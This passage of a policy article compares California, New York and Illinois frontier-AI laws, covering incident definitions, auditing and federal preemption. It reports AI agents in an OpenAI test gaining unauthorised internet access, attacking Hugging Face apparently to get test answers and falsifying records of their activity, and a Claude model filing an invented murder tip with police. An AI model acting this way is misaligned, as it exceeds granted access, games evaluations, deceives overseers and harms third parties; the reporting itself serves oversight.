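Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish "a high-level summary of the audit findings" and a redacted copy. Officials also get a redacted copy, and the Act lets the developer keep its redactions even when officials ask for access to the report. Another clause refers to unredacted reports in the state's possession, so officials may have some other way to obtain them. The European Commission, by contrast, automatically receives the full audits of large platforms.

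### Holding companies to their own plans

The three laws specify the topics a framework must cover, but the developer decides what to promise on each. None of them sets a level of safety that a model must reach. A developer that promises four weeks of outside testing before every release breaks the law if it stops after three, while one that promises only to consider outside testing can skip it and still comply.

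The main argument for this approach is that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the governor, first set out the approach under the name "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the companies hold much of the expertise and that AI changes quickly. A rule written too early may entrench a bad method, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. In the meantime, SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes the law as starting with transparency so that future regulation can build on it.

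The laws also make previously voluntary promises enforceable. According to SB 53, the major developers had already published frameworks, but not all reported consistently. The attorney general can now seek a fine when a large developer ignores its framework or makes a materially false statement about following it.

One criticism is that the most cautious company takes on the most legal risk, which gives its lawyers a reason to make the framework vague. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Facebook's early privacy assessments had a similar flaw, because the company's managers wrote the claims that PwC checked.

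Some critics blame lobbying for the law's omissions. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that pressure from the technology industry had weakened it. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Newsom has since moved closer to the critics' position. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, a November 2026 announcement by the Governor of California, recommends that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards. It also calls for mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and for the state to have the power to order an emergency shutdown. Newsom uses the announcement to criticise President Trump for leaving AI regulation to the companies, though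 SB 53 lets companies decide how safe their own models must be.

### California's first year

SB 53's first year has produced little public evidence about how well the law works. Incident reports are confidential, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

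The hearing concerned the most serious incident of the year. During an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test in June and July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) gained unauthorised access to the internet. Around 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, another AI company, apparently to get the answers to the test. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, but a state official told the hearing that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

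The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

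The last kind of incident doesn't require a victim, so it came closest to covering the attack. An independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had falsified some records of their own activity, but the law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A stricter regulator might have reached a different view, because a test of hacking skill is not obviously a test of whether a model will deceive its developer. The official's reported remarks don't explain which condition the attack failed to meet. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

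That is reasonable in general, but it is odd that a law partly about losing control of AI did not cover an attack on another company by hundreds of AI agents. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover later disclosures of unauthorised access by models from Anthropic and Meta. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI attack. He said this while running for Congress, and a yearly audit might not have caught a test that went wrong over a few weeks.

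The clearest sign of enforcement so far is California Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation of the attack. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but Chen (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, that the company had asked the state to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards".

### The false murder tip

A smaller incident shows more clearly how narrow the definition is. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model reached a public website about unsolved killings in Philadelphia and filed a false tip.

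The model wrote in the tip that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases or entering personal data, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic published its account on 9 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

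None of the three laws would have required Anthropic to report the false tip. They define the same four kinds of critical safety incident, and the tip fits none of them. Nobody had tampered with the model's weights, and nobody was hurt. The model misled the police, not its developer. Even if a false tip counted as a serious crime, the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. Haiku is also one of Anthropic's smaller models and may not have been trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

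If detectives had believed the tip, raided the wrong house and injured someone, Anthropic might have had to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury. A wrongful arrest without an injury would still not have qualified.

If the definition had covered the tip, the deadlines for reporting it would have run from when Anthropic learned of it, not from when it happened. Suppose Anthropic had discovered the tip on 18 September, two months after it happened. California would have required a report by 3 October. The New York and Illinois rules, which were not yet in force, would have required one by 21 September. None of these rules would have penalised the two months before discovery, and a company that monitors its models poorly may discover, and therefore report, incidents later. The reports would also have gone confidentially to state officials, not to the police in Philadelphia.

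A wider definition could cover any unauthorised action a model takes on someone else's system, even if it does no harm. Aviation regulators learn a lot from confidential reports of near misses. But a wider definition could also produce many trivial reports, like those the American child-exploitation tip line has to sort through. A state could limit this by asking for immediate notice of serious cases and a quarterly list of the rest. Newsom's November recommendations include expanding incident reporting.

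### Who will audit AI companies

The investigation of the OpenAI attack shows the value and current limits of outside scrutiny. METR and Redwood Research had access only because OpenAI agreed. Mission Local reports that they could examine 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. The public therefore learned a lot about what the agents did, but much less about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

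In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his co-authors proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to make such limits explicit. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Readers could use the stated level to judge how much confidence an audit deserves, which EU platform audits often leave unclear. But deeper access alone does not make an auditor independent of the company that hires it.

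California has begun to regulate AI auditors through two laws that Newsom signed in 2026, neither of which requires frontier developers to hire one. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. An early analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), describes these as minimum standards for audits that other state laws require. SB 813 provides for "independent verification organizations", which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum. AI safety groups supported SB 813, and technology trade associations opposed it.

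Auditors will find it hard to be independent in such a small field. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports. These moves are not improper, but an auditor who may soon want a job at a leading developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

The dispute over licensing evaluators has also reached Congress, where Anthropic had been circulating a confidential bill that Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Licensing would let the government exclude incompetent or compromised evaluators, and losing a licence would be a serious penalty for a dishonest one. But licensing could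 also shut out small research groups or delay audits while officials decide who qualifies. A public registry with enforceable standards, as in California, is a possible compromise if the state removes bad auditors.

### Attempts to override the state laws

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Under the order, states that do not comply could lose federal broadband funding, Government Technology reports. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Hochul went ahead and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

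Congress could override the states, and Anthropic's draft bill would have done so for some of their laws. The company said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A single national rule would spare developers three sets of deadlines. But the three laws are already similar, so the benefit might be modest, and a weak federal law could remove the Illinois audits before the first one takes place. California and Illinois have barred their own cities from making rules for frontier developers.

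California and New York would let a developer follow equivalent federal rules instead of their own, but only for incident reporting. Illinois would accept equivalent federal rules in place of its whole Act, but only if those rules also require independent audits at least as strict as the Act's.
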